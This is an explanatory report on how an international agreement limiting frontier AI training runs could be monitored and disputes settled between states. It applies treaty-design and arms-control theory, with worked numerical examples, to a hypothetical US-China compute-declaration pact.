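# Monitoring and dispute resolution in international agreements on frontier AI training

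## What such an agreement would contain, and what exists today

In an international agreement on frontier AI training, states would promise to limit, or at least declare to one another, the very large computations that produce the most capable AI models. As of December 2026 no such agreement exists, though researchers have proposed several. The promise would be easier to write than the rest of the agreement, which would have to settle how each state learns what the others are doing, who decides when one accuses another of cheating, and what the accuser may then do.

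### Training runs and compute thresholds

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with many thousands of batches. A training run is any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters in this way, so further training of an existing model counts. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. This is roughly the definition in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

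Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and might average half that in a large run. At that rate, one chip would need about 6,300 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and finishing in a hundred days would take roughly 23,000 chips. Newer chips reduce that number, but it is still far more than a handful.

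The chips are specialised because training consists mostly of simple multiplications that a machine can do at the same time. An ordinary processor handles relatively few at once, while an AI chip handles thousands. The AI chips also have to work as one machine, because each adjustment to the parameters draws on results from all of them. This requires fast cables between chips, buildings full of racks, and enough power and cooling to run them. "Compute" is the usual word for both this computing work and the chips that can do it.

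A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which some duty applies. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, and the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Compute thresholds are attractive for an international agreement because compute requires physical hardware. States can count chips and see large data centres, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

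### The example agreement

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article by the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. They would ban any run above that amount unless its operator had declared it and opened it to monitoring. Daley does not specify the amount. This report calls this the example agreement.

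The agreement puts no limit on capability. A state may train as large a model as it can afford if it declares its runs, which gives its rival notice. Daley considers this trade plausible if both governments expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. A leading state that does expect a monopoly has little reason to warn its rival. The article assumes, without trying to prove, that a bargain is available. It also considers only two parties, though a real arrangement would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and rent them out.

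Monitoring would rely mainly on records of how operators use their chips, checked against inventories of the chips. Each state would require its laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters, under national law, to keep records that show any tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of those records and compare them with other monitoring. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access, which is an inspection under rules that protect secrets irrelevant to compliance.

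It is much less settled who would judge breaches. Daley wants a rapid challenge process and wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. But someone would still have to decide whether a particular breach had happened, and Daley argues that no cryptographic protocol can choose whom both governments will trust to weigh ambiguous evidence. The consequences of a finding are a little clearer. They would increase by degrees and could include, for example, closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

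Daley concedes that the threshold has a weakness. It measures the computation used to train a model, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. Better algorithms may let a training run below the threshold produce a model that the drafters wanted to cover, and some models gain abilities without further training by computing for longer when they answer. The threshold in the example agreement is therefore a warning sign, and the parties would have to revise it as the technology changed.

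### Rule, monitoring, verification, dispute resolution, enforcement

Writers on this subject often use "verification" for nearly every part of an agreement other than the rule itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, for instance, defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, then adds that some verification technologies could also prevent violations. Using the term this broadly is convenient in a short brief, but it makes it harder to see where an agreement can fail.

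The rule is a promise to declare training runs above the threshold. It must define its terms clearly enough to establish when a party has broken it. For example, it must specify whether a laboratory that trains one model on three clusters in turn has carried out one run or three.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, such as chip counts, power use or logs. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is complying. Two governments can look at the same logs and disagree about compliance because they differ in how much doubt they will accept. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and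 the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about tolerable risk rather than seismologists' estimates. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Dispute resolution is the agreed procedure for handling an accusation once the judgments conflict. Enforcement is what happens to a state that broke the rule. People confuse these two more often than any others, perhaps because in a domestic court one seems to lead straight to the other. Between states, either can occur without the other. A government can retaliate on its own suspicion without any procedure, and a tribunal can find a breach that nobody punishes.

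A proposal may cover some of these in detail and omit the rest. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company that supplies the compute checks the notification before granting access. This scheme has a rule, some monitoring and a crude form of enforcement, since a developer without a valid notification gets no compute. But it has no procedure for a government that believes its rival is accepting false notifications.

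### Ways to settle an accusation

Suppose Chinese analysts conclude that an American laboratory has split one large training run among three cloud companies to keep each part below the threshold. The laboratory says it ran three separate experiments. States have several procedures for handling such a dispute, which differ mainly in how much control the accused keeps.

Consultation leaves the accused state with nearly all the control. If China suspected the United States of a violation, for example, Chinese officials would present their evidence, and American officials could explain or decline to. Consultation is private and can start within days, which suits honest misunderstandings, but a state that has cheated can use the meetings to stall.

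In fact-finding, the parties ask a technical body, here the joint secretariat, to establish the facts. Its staff might examine whether parameters passed from one cluster to the next, which would suggest a single training run. They would report what happened without deciding whether it was a breach. How well this works depends largely on whether the accused party may refuse them access.

A political council goes further, because representatives of the member states discuss the evidence and decide, by vote or consensus, whether a breach occurred and what to do. They can consider factors a technician would ignore, such as relations between the parties, and can accept a remedy without requiring a state to admit a breach. In the example agreement, the council would have only two members, each able to block the other, so it would amount to consultation. To get more than that, the parties would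 have to add other states or a neutral chair.

In binding adjudication, arbitrators or judges apply the text of the agreement, and the losing party is obliged to follow their ruling even if it disagrees. The International Court of Justice, the best-known body of this kind, can hear a case only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and its cases commonly last for years. A training run may last a few months, and Daley observes that detecting a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. An agreement can combine the procedures, starting with consultation and escalating if it fails, but the run continues during each step.

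### What exists in December 2026

Governments have produced a treaty, a dialogue, an oral understanding, a declaration and an appeal related to this subject, but none of them limits AI training.

| Arrangement | Limits training? | Provides monitoring? | Settles disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | No | Each state reports on itself | Negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose |
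| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Notices of serious incidents, on terms not yet public | No known procedure |
| US-China understanding on military AI | No | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared incident alerts | No known procedure |
| UN Secretary-General's call | No | Asks for independent oversight | No |

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that month, but China took no part in the negotiations. It is the only legally binding treaty of the five. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values, so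 most training runs fall outside the convention. National defence is also excluded.

The convention has only light provisions for monitoring and disputes. Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the member states, on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and private companies. The first report is due within two years of joining, and others follow periodically. Under Article 29, parties that disagree over the convention's interpretation or application must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, which may include the Conference. This puts the convention at the consultation end of the range, with a council as an option. A treaty can therefore be hard law without giving any court the power to rule on a breach, a combination that theorists of treaty design have tried to explain.

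The United States and China are the parties that matter most for the example agreement, and so far they have agreed to talk. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. The two countries set up the dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it, according to a Chinese commerce ministry text in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). The two sides held a first exchange during those talks, promised another by the end of November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel after the leaders' Washington summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to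 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House describes the channel as a way to de-escalate serious incidents. Its announcement gave no starting date and defined neither the incidents nor the information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do when it received an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for alerting each other.

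Even a well-run channel would do a different job from the example agreement. A country would send an incident notice after something had gone wrong, such as an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital, but would declare a training run before anything had happened. Scale alone doesn't determine whether there is an incident, since a very large run may cause none and a modest model may cause a bad one. The other side may also fail to answer. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

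One Chinese commentary, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argued that the governments must settle which incidents to report, how fast, what to share, and how to deal with a side that does not report. The published terms do not settle the last question, which concerns enforcement.

The US and China had confirmed November 27 for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether they met that day. The American agenda, as Bessent described it in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), included exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release, but not limits on training. Some analysts also favor leaving such limits out. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice rather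 than anything resembling an arms-control deal.

Trump and Xi went a step further in Shenzhen in November, on a different subject, military AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

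American export controls directly affect training compute, but they are one government's measure against another. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, The Straits Times reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These controls can limit what China can train, but they do not require either country to declare a training run to the other.

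Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China, the two governments in the example agreement, did not sign, but the signatories include some of the American companies whose training runs that agreement would cover.

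Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The call does not bind any state. VOA reported that Trump had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology only days earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

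## Why states may gain by leaving out binding provisions

The Council of Europe's AI convention binds its members, but no court can rule that one of them has broken it. Such treaties are common, but they are puzzling if one thinks of a treaty as a contract. Two companies negotiating a complicated deal would be unlikely to bar every court from hearing disputes about it. States would seem to need judges even more than companies do, because no police force enforces their promises.

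Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, argues in *The Design of International Agreements* (2003 draft, published 2005) that states sometimes do better with a weak agreement even when both sides are sincere. He calls hard law (an agreement that states intend as legally binding), dispute resolution and monitoring "design elements". Each makes a violation more damaging to the state that commits it, and so makes that state's promise more credible.

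States can include these elements in strong or weak forms. Raustiala (2010) observes in *Information and International Agreements* that monitoring, for example, ranges from extensive, intrusive systems to self-reporting that is often unreliable. The elements can also substitute for one another. According to Guzman, a treaty with strict monitoring and no tribunal might put as much pressure on its members as one with a tribunal and little monitoring.

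### How often states accept a judge

Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, looked for mandatory dispute clauses in 100 treaties that the United Nations had published up to May 1998. He counted only clauses that let one state take another before a neutral third party without needing the other state's consent again once a dispute has begun. A promise to negotiate or to try conciliation did not count. Twenty treaties had a mandatory clause, and twelve of those were bilateral investment treaties, under which a government that seizes a foreign company's property must pay compensation.

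Guzman cites an older and much larger count by the lawyer Louis Sohn. Of some 17,000 treaties that states had registered with the League of Nations or the United Nations by 1976, fewer than 4,000 had any clause on settling disputes peacefully, and many of those clauses required only negotiation.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos put the figure higher, at half, in her 2007 article *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?* She used a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and extended this approach in the dataset she introduced in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009).

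Definitions explain part of the gap, since Koremenos counts milder procedures that Guzman leaves out. But Sohn counted mild procedures too and still found them in less than a quarter of treaties, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the samples. Sohn's total covered everything that states had registered, presumably including much routine business, while Koremenos chose four fields in which cooperation is often difficult. For the example agreement between the United States and China, her figure is the better guide to whether there would be any dispute procedure, and Guzman's to whether the two governments would agree to be bound by a judge's ruling. Guzman notes that most military agreements have no clause binding the parties in this way.

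### A penalty that nobody collects

If a supplier breaks a contract and costs its customer a million dollars, a court can order the supplier to pay the customer that amount. Apart from lawyers' fees, the payment doesn't reduce the two companies' combined wealth, because the customer gains exactly what the supplier loses. The companies can therefore agree in advance to go to court without reducing the deal's total value to them.

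States almost never pay one another damages. A state that breaks an agreement mostly loses reputation, which makes other governments less willing to deal with it or leads them to demand more in return. Guzman compares reputation to collateral that a state pledges when it makes a promise, but the injured party can't keep this collateral when the promise is broken. If Russia broke an agreement with the United States to cut nuclear stockpiles, governments everywhere would trust Russia less, and the United States would gain only a slightly better estimate of how far to trust Russia. Retaliation usually doesn't compensate the injured party either. Trade restrictions, for instance, hurt the country that imposes them as well as the one that broke the rules.

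Guzman calls it a "joint loss" when one party loses something that no other party gains. Stronger provisions make violations rarer, but they increase the joint loss from each violation that still happens.

He sorts the possible outcomes after signature into three classes. In the first, both states comply with or without strong provisions, so the provisions only add the cost of running them. In the second, the states comply only because of the provisions, and the parties benefit from having them. In the third, a state violates the agreement anyway, and strong provisions leave the parties worse off because the violator suffers a larger penalty without any increase in compliance.

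All three situations could occur under the example agreement. A government might be happy to declare its large training runs because it wants the other side's declarations and has nothing to hide. It might see a modest advantage in one secret run but decide that the risk of a public ruling outweighs that advantage. Or it might believe that a secret run would give it a lasting lead over its rival, and so care little about a ruling. When the two governments negotiate, neither knows which situation will arise, so they have to weigh the violations a clause would prevent against the extra damage it would cause if a violation happened anyway.

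Money damages would remove much of the problem, so Guzman recommends that states use them more often, though he admits he can't explain why states resist them. The twelve investment treaties in his count fit this part of the theory well because they provide compensation. He also points out that withdrawing compliance can partly substitute for damages. A state that stops complying in response to a violation frees itself from the burden of complying and takes a benefit away from the violator, which works somewhat like a payment from the violator to the victim. Under the example agreement, the United States could respond this way if China concealed a training run. It could stop declaring its own runs, and China would lose its view of American training.

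### The arithmetic

Guzman illustrates the trade-off with two states that have made an environmental agreement and must decide whether to add a dispute clause. If both comply, each gets 5. If both violate, each gets 0 without the clause and −2 with it, because a tribunal ruling against a violator harms its reputation. Without the clause, the chance of compliance is 50 percent.

| | Chance of compliance | Calculation | Expected value to each state |
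|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 50% | 0.5 × 5 | 2.5 |
| Weakly effective clause | 60% | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 | 2.2 |
| More effective clause | 70% | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 | 2.9 |

A clause that raises compliance from 50 to 60 percent makes the agreement more reliable but lowers its value, because the extra compliance adds 0.5 and the remaining violations subtract 0.8. The clause is worth including if it raises compliance to 70 percent.

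The break-even point lies between the two. If *x* is the chance of compliance with the clause, the states are indifferent when 5*x* − 2(1 − *x*) = 2.5. This simplifies to 7*x* = 4.5, so *x* is about 64 percent.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *P* be the value of compliance to each state, *p* the chance of compliance without the clause, *q* the amount by which the clause raises that chance, and *R* the loss from an adverse ruling. The clause is worth including if

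*qP* > (1 − *p* − *q*)*R*.

A binding dispute resolution clause is worth including if the extra compliance it produces, multiplied by the value of compliance (*P*), exceeds the chance that a violation happens anyway, multiplied by the loss the ruling then causes (*R*). The clause must therefore prevent more than *R*/(*P* + *R*) of the violations that would otherwise occur. With Guzman's numbers, that is two sevenths, or about 29 percent.

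States can also lower their expected losses by promising less. In another of Guzman's examples, an ambitious agreement is worth 100 to the parties together, but there is a 50 percent chance of a violation that would reduce that value by 30, so its expected value is 85. A diluted version is worth only 95, but the chance of violation is 10 percent, so its expected value is 92 and the parties choose it. This could be one reason to prefer declarations to a cap on the size of training runs. A state gives up less by making declarations, so it has less to gain by cheating.

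### Four predictions for the example agreement

Guzman expects states to choose stronger provisions when an agreement has many members, the stakes are low, a tribunal can judge it accurately, and violations are rare. The 2003 draft only lists these predictions. Most of the reasoning comes from Guzman's 2002 article, which develops it for dispute clauses.

The number of members matters because a ruling tells every government something about whom to trust. In a deal between two states, most of that benefit goes to outsiders. In a large agreement, more of it goes to members, which offsets some of the violator's loss. Guzman adds that the real issue is how much the members deal with one another, which may be why NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, had dispute clauses. The example agreement has only two members, which suggests weak provisions. But the United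 States and China are each other's main competitors in frontier training, so proof that one was cheating would be more useful to the other than to anyone else. Adding the countries that host chips and rent them out would strengthen the case for a dispute clause.

High stakes are a reason to leave out a tribunal. Guzman argues that when a great deal is at stake, reputation rarely changes whether a state complies, so a dispute resolution clause lowers the agreement's expected value and hardly improves compliance. In his numerical example, a clause that raised compliance only from 50 to 52 percent would cut the expected value from 2.5 to 1.64. The usual explanation is that governments won't let a judge decide something they can't risk losing, but Guzman thinks this is incomplete because a state that loses can ignore the ruling and accept the damage to its reputation. His argument roughly fits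 a government that thinks frontier AI will decide military or economic power, and its prediction is probably the one that weighs most against a strong court in the example agreement.

A tribunal that often makes mistakes is less able to deter violations. If it blames the wrong state a quarter of the time, other governments will partly discount its rulings, so violators have less to fear. If it is wrong half the time, it deters nobody. Guzman also counts as a mistake any ruling that goes beyond what the parties meant to promise, which may be why states avoid tribunals in open-ended agreements. The example agreement's FLOP limit would be much easier to judge than a ban on "dangerous" models. But a tribunal might still have to decide whether work on three clusters was one training run, and the parties would have to revise the limit as algorithms improved.

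The last prediction, from the abstract of the working-paper version of *The Cost of Credibility*, is that dispute clauses are more likely where compliance would be high without them. If violations are rare, the parties seldom suffer the joint loss. On this view, a government that doubts the other party's sincerity should be wary of a clause. Suspicion between nuclear powers has often been strong. The United States and Russia, for example, each accused the other of breaking their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

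This prediction is weaker than it looks. In the earlier example, a clause that prevents one violation in five lowers the expected value from 2.5 to 2.2 if compliance without it is 50 percent, and from 4.5 to 4.44 if compliance is 90 percent. The loss is much smaller in the second case, but the clause is still not worth including. Rare violations favour a clause only if it also prevents a larger share of them, or if some other factor outweighs the loss. Guzman's 2002 model includes one such factor, the trust a state earns simply by agreeing to face a tribunal, but he expects that benefit to shrink as well when nobody doubted the state in the first place.

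### When only one side cheats

The worked example makes the odd assumption that if one state violates the agreement, so does the other. Guzman says in a footnote that his results do not need this assumption. The general trade-off does hold without it, but the particular numbers depend heavily on it.

The 2002 article assumes that two states that both want to leave an agreement will drop it. Neither takes the other to a tribunal, so neither suffers a reputational loss. Under that assumption, the −2 in the 2003 example disappears. A clause that raises compliance to 60 percent is then worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is more than 2.5.

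The more realistic case for the example agreement is that one government trains in secret while the other declares its runs. The 2002 model covers this. Let *N* be the cheat's gain, *L* the victim's loss, *s* the share of violations that a given state expects to commit itself, and *a* the trust it earns by accepting the clause. Rearranged slightly, Guzman's condition for that state to want the clause is

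*qP* + *a* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L* > *s*[(1 − *p* − *q*)*R* + *qN*].

A binding provision benefits a state by increasing compliance and trust and by reducing how often the other side cheats. But the state also gives up what it would have gained by cheating when the provision stops it, and it faces rulings against it when it cheats anyway.

Guzman does not put numbers into this version, but most of them can come from his later example, where the victim loses 5. A state whose partner complies will cheat if it gains more than 5 from cheating, or more than 7 if it would lose 2 from a ruling. The violations that the clause prevents are therefore worth between 5 and 7 to the cheating state, so 6 is a reasonable middle value for *N*. Suppose each state expects to commit half the violations and *a* is zero. If a clause raises compliance from 50 to 60 percent, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is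 0.70, so the clause that failed in the original example now narrowly passes.

The balance also depends on which state expects to cheat. A state that expects to commit four of every five violations gets 0.60 on the left and 1.12 on the right, so it refuses the clause, while its partner wants it. Both must consent, so the agreement either omits the clause or includes some payment to the reluctant state. In an agreement on frontier AI training, the reluctant state might be a leader with more to gain from one large secret run, or a trailing state that sees cheating as its best way to catch up.

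### The value of a warning

Guzman uses a dispute clause as his example and says the same analysis applies to hard law and monitoring. This seems wrong for monitoring. He treats monitoring as a way to expose violators, so that breaking the agreement harms them more. But a government that monitors its rival also wants to know what the rival is doing, and that knowledge is useful even if it deters no one and leads to no punishment.

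Suppose American monitors find that China has started a very large undeclared run. The United States might confront China in private while the run is still going, prepare its defences against what the model could do, or reconsider its own plans. Guzman's example has no term for any of this. If we add one, and say that each violation now also brings a warning worth 1 to each state, the calculation for 60 percent compliance becomes

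0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−2 + 1) = 2.6.

The provision that was worth 2.2 is now worth 2.6, compared with 2.5 without it. A warning worth 0.75 would break even. In general, if *W* is the value of a warning, monitoring is worth having when *qP* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*W* > (1 − *p* − *q*)*R*. If *W* is larger than *R*, monitoring is worth having even when it prevents no violations.

The number 1 is invented, and the true value could be lower for several reasons. The parties would have to subtract the expense of monitoring and the value of any secrets they lose through inspection. The warning must also come in time, since Daley's point about a model that someone has already trained and copied applies here too. And *W* has to be a gain to the two states together. If a warning only lets China cancel out an American lead, China gains only what America loses. Even then the warning does some good because, like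 damages, it makes cheating less profitable without destroying anything.

Monitoring can also help when both sides comply. A government that can see that its rival has no secret training run has less reason to start one. Guzman notes that monitoring makes others less likely to mistake compliance for cheating, but he treats this only as another way to make states lose more by violating.

This is a reason to treat monitoring and tribunals separately, although Guzman treats them alike. A tribunal that took two years to rule would impose the reputational loss but provide no warning. Monitors who reported only to the two governments could provide the warning with much less public disgrace. Deterrence would be weaker, however, because secret proceedings shame a violator less, as Brewster (2013) notes in *Pricing Compliance*.

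### Other reasons to avoid a strong agreement

Guzman offers joint loss as an addition to some of the other explanations for weak agreements, but he rejects the explanation that states want to keep control of their disputes and prefer diplomacy to judges. He replies that a dispute clause does not stop states from negotiating. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a mandatory procedure, between 35 and 40 percent of cases settle before a panel of judges takes them up. A dispute clause changes what each side can expect if talks fail, and so changes the terms of the settlement.

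Guzman also doubts that states simply fear losing. A state that might lose a case might equally win one, so fear alone explains little unless states are risk-averse. He sees no reason why they would be, because a state has so many agreements that gains and losses even out, and because a clause that improves compliance can itself reduce risk. The first argument works better for fisheries than for frontier AI. If a government believes that one undeclared training run could change the balance of power, it can't count on winning the next dispute to make up for it. The argument about compliance still holds, and might matter more when a single violation could do so much damage.

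Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), give two reasons that bear on the example agreement. One is that states facing an uncertain future may prefer soft law, an agreement they do not intend as legally binding, because it is easier to adapt. Guzman objects that each state wants flexibility for itself but firmness from its partner, and that a binding treaty can include whatever rules for amendment and withdrawal the parties choose. His objection seems right for the compute threshold. The parties could write an annual revision into a treaty, and would not have to leave the whole promise non-binding because one number will go out of date.

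States may also leave out binding provisions to avoid what Abbott and Snidal call sovereignty costs. These range from an unwelcome outcome on a single issue to the loss of authority over a whole field of policy and, at worst, outside interference in how a state governs its own people and territory. Guzman dismisses appeals to sovereignty as too vague to explain why states accept tribunals in some agreements and not in others. But the joint loss in his theory arises only after a violation, so a government certain that both sides would comply should have no objection to a powerful tribunal. Sovereignty costs, which his theory leaves out, arise even if everyone complies. An American president might intend to declare every large training run and still refuse to let a joint secretariat with Chinese staff examine the records of American laboratories. For agreements on AI training, this looks like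 at least as serious an obstacle as the fear of an adverse ruling.

Guzman accepts that domestic politics is part of the explanation. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but can make a non-binding arrangement alone and much faster. Groups that want an agreement usually press for a treaty, opponents want no agreement, and soft law may be the compromise. Politics can also favour stronger provisions. Leaders look weak if they give way in negotiations, but if they lose before a tribunal they can tell voters they had no choice. Punishing a foreign violator may win them support at home, so the penalty is not purely a loss for them.

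Koremenos offers a simpler account. She argues that states include a dispute procedure when they face a problem that calls for one, such as a strong temptation to cheat or doubt about what the other side is doing, and her data support this link. States may leave the procedure out because they face no such problem or, as Koremenos (2011) adds, because other features of the agreement serve the same purpose. Her finding seems to conflict with Guzman's claim that likely violations discourage clauses, since temptation makes violations likely. The two accounts are compatible if clauses often prevent a large share of violations, because Guzman's own condition then favours including them. But Guzman left formal tests of his theory for later work, so his fourth prediction, taken as a general rule, has less evidence to support it than her finding.

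Under the example agreement, both governments would have strong reasons to cheat and trouble seeing what the other was doing. Koremenos's account implies that they should therefore want a dispute procedure, but Guzman's implies that they should be wary of one if they expect many violations that it could not stop. Both accounts could hold, because Koremenos's category of dispute procedures is broader and includes consultation and other mild procedures that produce no public finding of guilt.

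### Doubts about reputation

Guzman's argument depends on reputation mattering. If other governments barely react to a ruling, a tribunal does little to harm or deter a violator, and the joint loss can't be a strong reason to leave it out.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that reputation has weaker and more complicated effects than most theorists suppose. When a state breaks one agreement, others have reason to doubt it only in certain other agreements, mainly those where similar pressures might lead it to cheat again. A government that hid a training run might therefore find it harder to reach deals on military technology but no harder to reach deals on fisheries or aviation. The loss could still be large for the United States or China, since each will want further AI agreements from the other. But in that case the state that trusts the violator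 less is also the injured party, and it will make more careful bargains as a result, so the penalty is a little less of a joint loss than Guzman assumes.

Rachel Brewster, a law professor at Duke, argues that a dispute procedure can reduce the damage a breach does to a state's reputation. Guzman and most other writers assume that it always adds to the damage. When a treaty attaches a fixed remedy to a breach, other governments may come to see the remedy as an acceptable alternative to compliance. A state that breaks the rule and then accepts the remedy can present itself as cooperative, because it has respected the procedure. Some negotiators may want this, since it lets their states depart from a rule occasionally without wrecking the agreement.

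The size of a remedy largely determines whether it punishes breach or permits it on set terms. A remedy that takes away at least everything the violator gained signals that states must obey the rule. One that only matches the harm, or applies only to the future, suggests that breach is acceptable if the violator accepts the remedy. The WTO allows retaliation only up to the continuing harm from a violation and gives no compensation for past harm, so a government can break a trade rule for years and stop when it loses the dispute.

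A secretly trained model would fit that system badly, because once the run is over there is no computation left to halt and the developer still has the parameters. If the example agreement set a modest, fixed loss of market access as the penalty for an undeclared run, a government might treat it as a licence fee that is small compared with the cost of the chips. Compliance could then be lower with the clause than without it. In that case *q*, in Guzman's notation, would be negative, and the clause would fail his test even if a ruling did no harm to the violator's reputation.

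Brewster also describes a benefit of tribunals that Guzman mentions only in passing. Without a tribunal, each government decides for itself whether the other has cheated, and a government that retaliates may look like the violator. The political scientist Alexander Thompson calls this the sanctioner's dilemma. If the United States suspended Chinese market access over a training run that China said never took place, other countries would have little basis for deciding which of them to believe. A credible finding would protect the United States if its accusation was true, or protect China and spare both countries the harm of a needless retaliation if it was false.

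## Why states may refuse to be monitored

Most of the evidence needed for a credible finding about a secret training run is inside the accused state's data centres. A government that fully intends to comply may still want to keep inspectors out, because they would also see information they don't need for the inspection.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states' reluctance to be monitored is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Two rivals who spend heavily on weapons eventually settle their disputes in a way that reflects their relative power. They could have agreed on the same settlement at the start and kept the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. That explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival look, and it doesn't explain why states so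 seldom do so.

They argue that monitoring must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that it make cheating so likely to be detected that no state tries it. The security requirement is that it not give the monitoring state information so useful that the state would rather exploit it than keep the agreement. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure one side reveals too much for the other to accept, the two sides cannot reach a deal, even though both would have gained from one.

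### When a deal is possible

Coe and Vaynman model one state that may arm and another that may monitor it, and find similar results when each state does both. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or an invasion. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when the arming state is open. Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests in arms.

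Under a deal, the arming state gets better offers in return for restraint and loses them if its rival discovers that it has cheated. If the periods are short enough to ignore the difference between a gain now and a gain in the next one, the deal deters cheating when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is what a cheating state gains from new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the largest possible reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

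If satellites and spies make *τ* high enough by themselves, the states can make a "closed" deal, with no inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors or hand over information, and the security requirement applies. Let *E* be the advantage that this openness would give the monitoring state in a conflict. If the two states would be in conflict without a deal, the requirement simplifies to

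*E* + (*λG* − *k*) ≤ *S*.

The savings from an agreement must outweigh both sides' temptation to abandon it. The monitoring state could exploit what it has learned, and the monitored state could expel the inspectors and then arm.

Coe and Vaynman don't put numbers into the model, so these are invented. Suppose *S* is 40, *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2, and the monitoring state's own spies would find nothing. Suppose also that *E* grows in proportion to the chance of detection and that the monitored state loses whatever its rival gains. The leak then adds *E* to *G* in the detection formula, because a state that has exposed its weaknesses has more to gain from new weapons.

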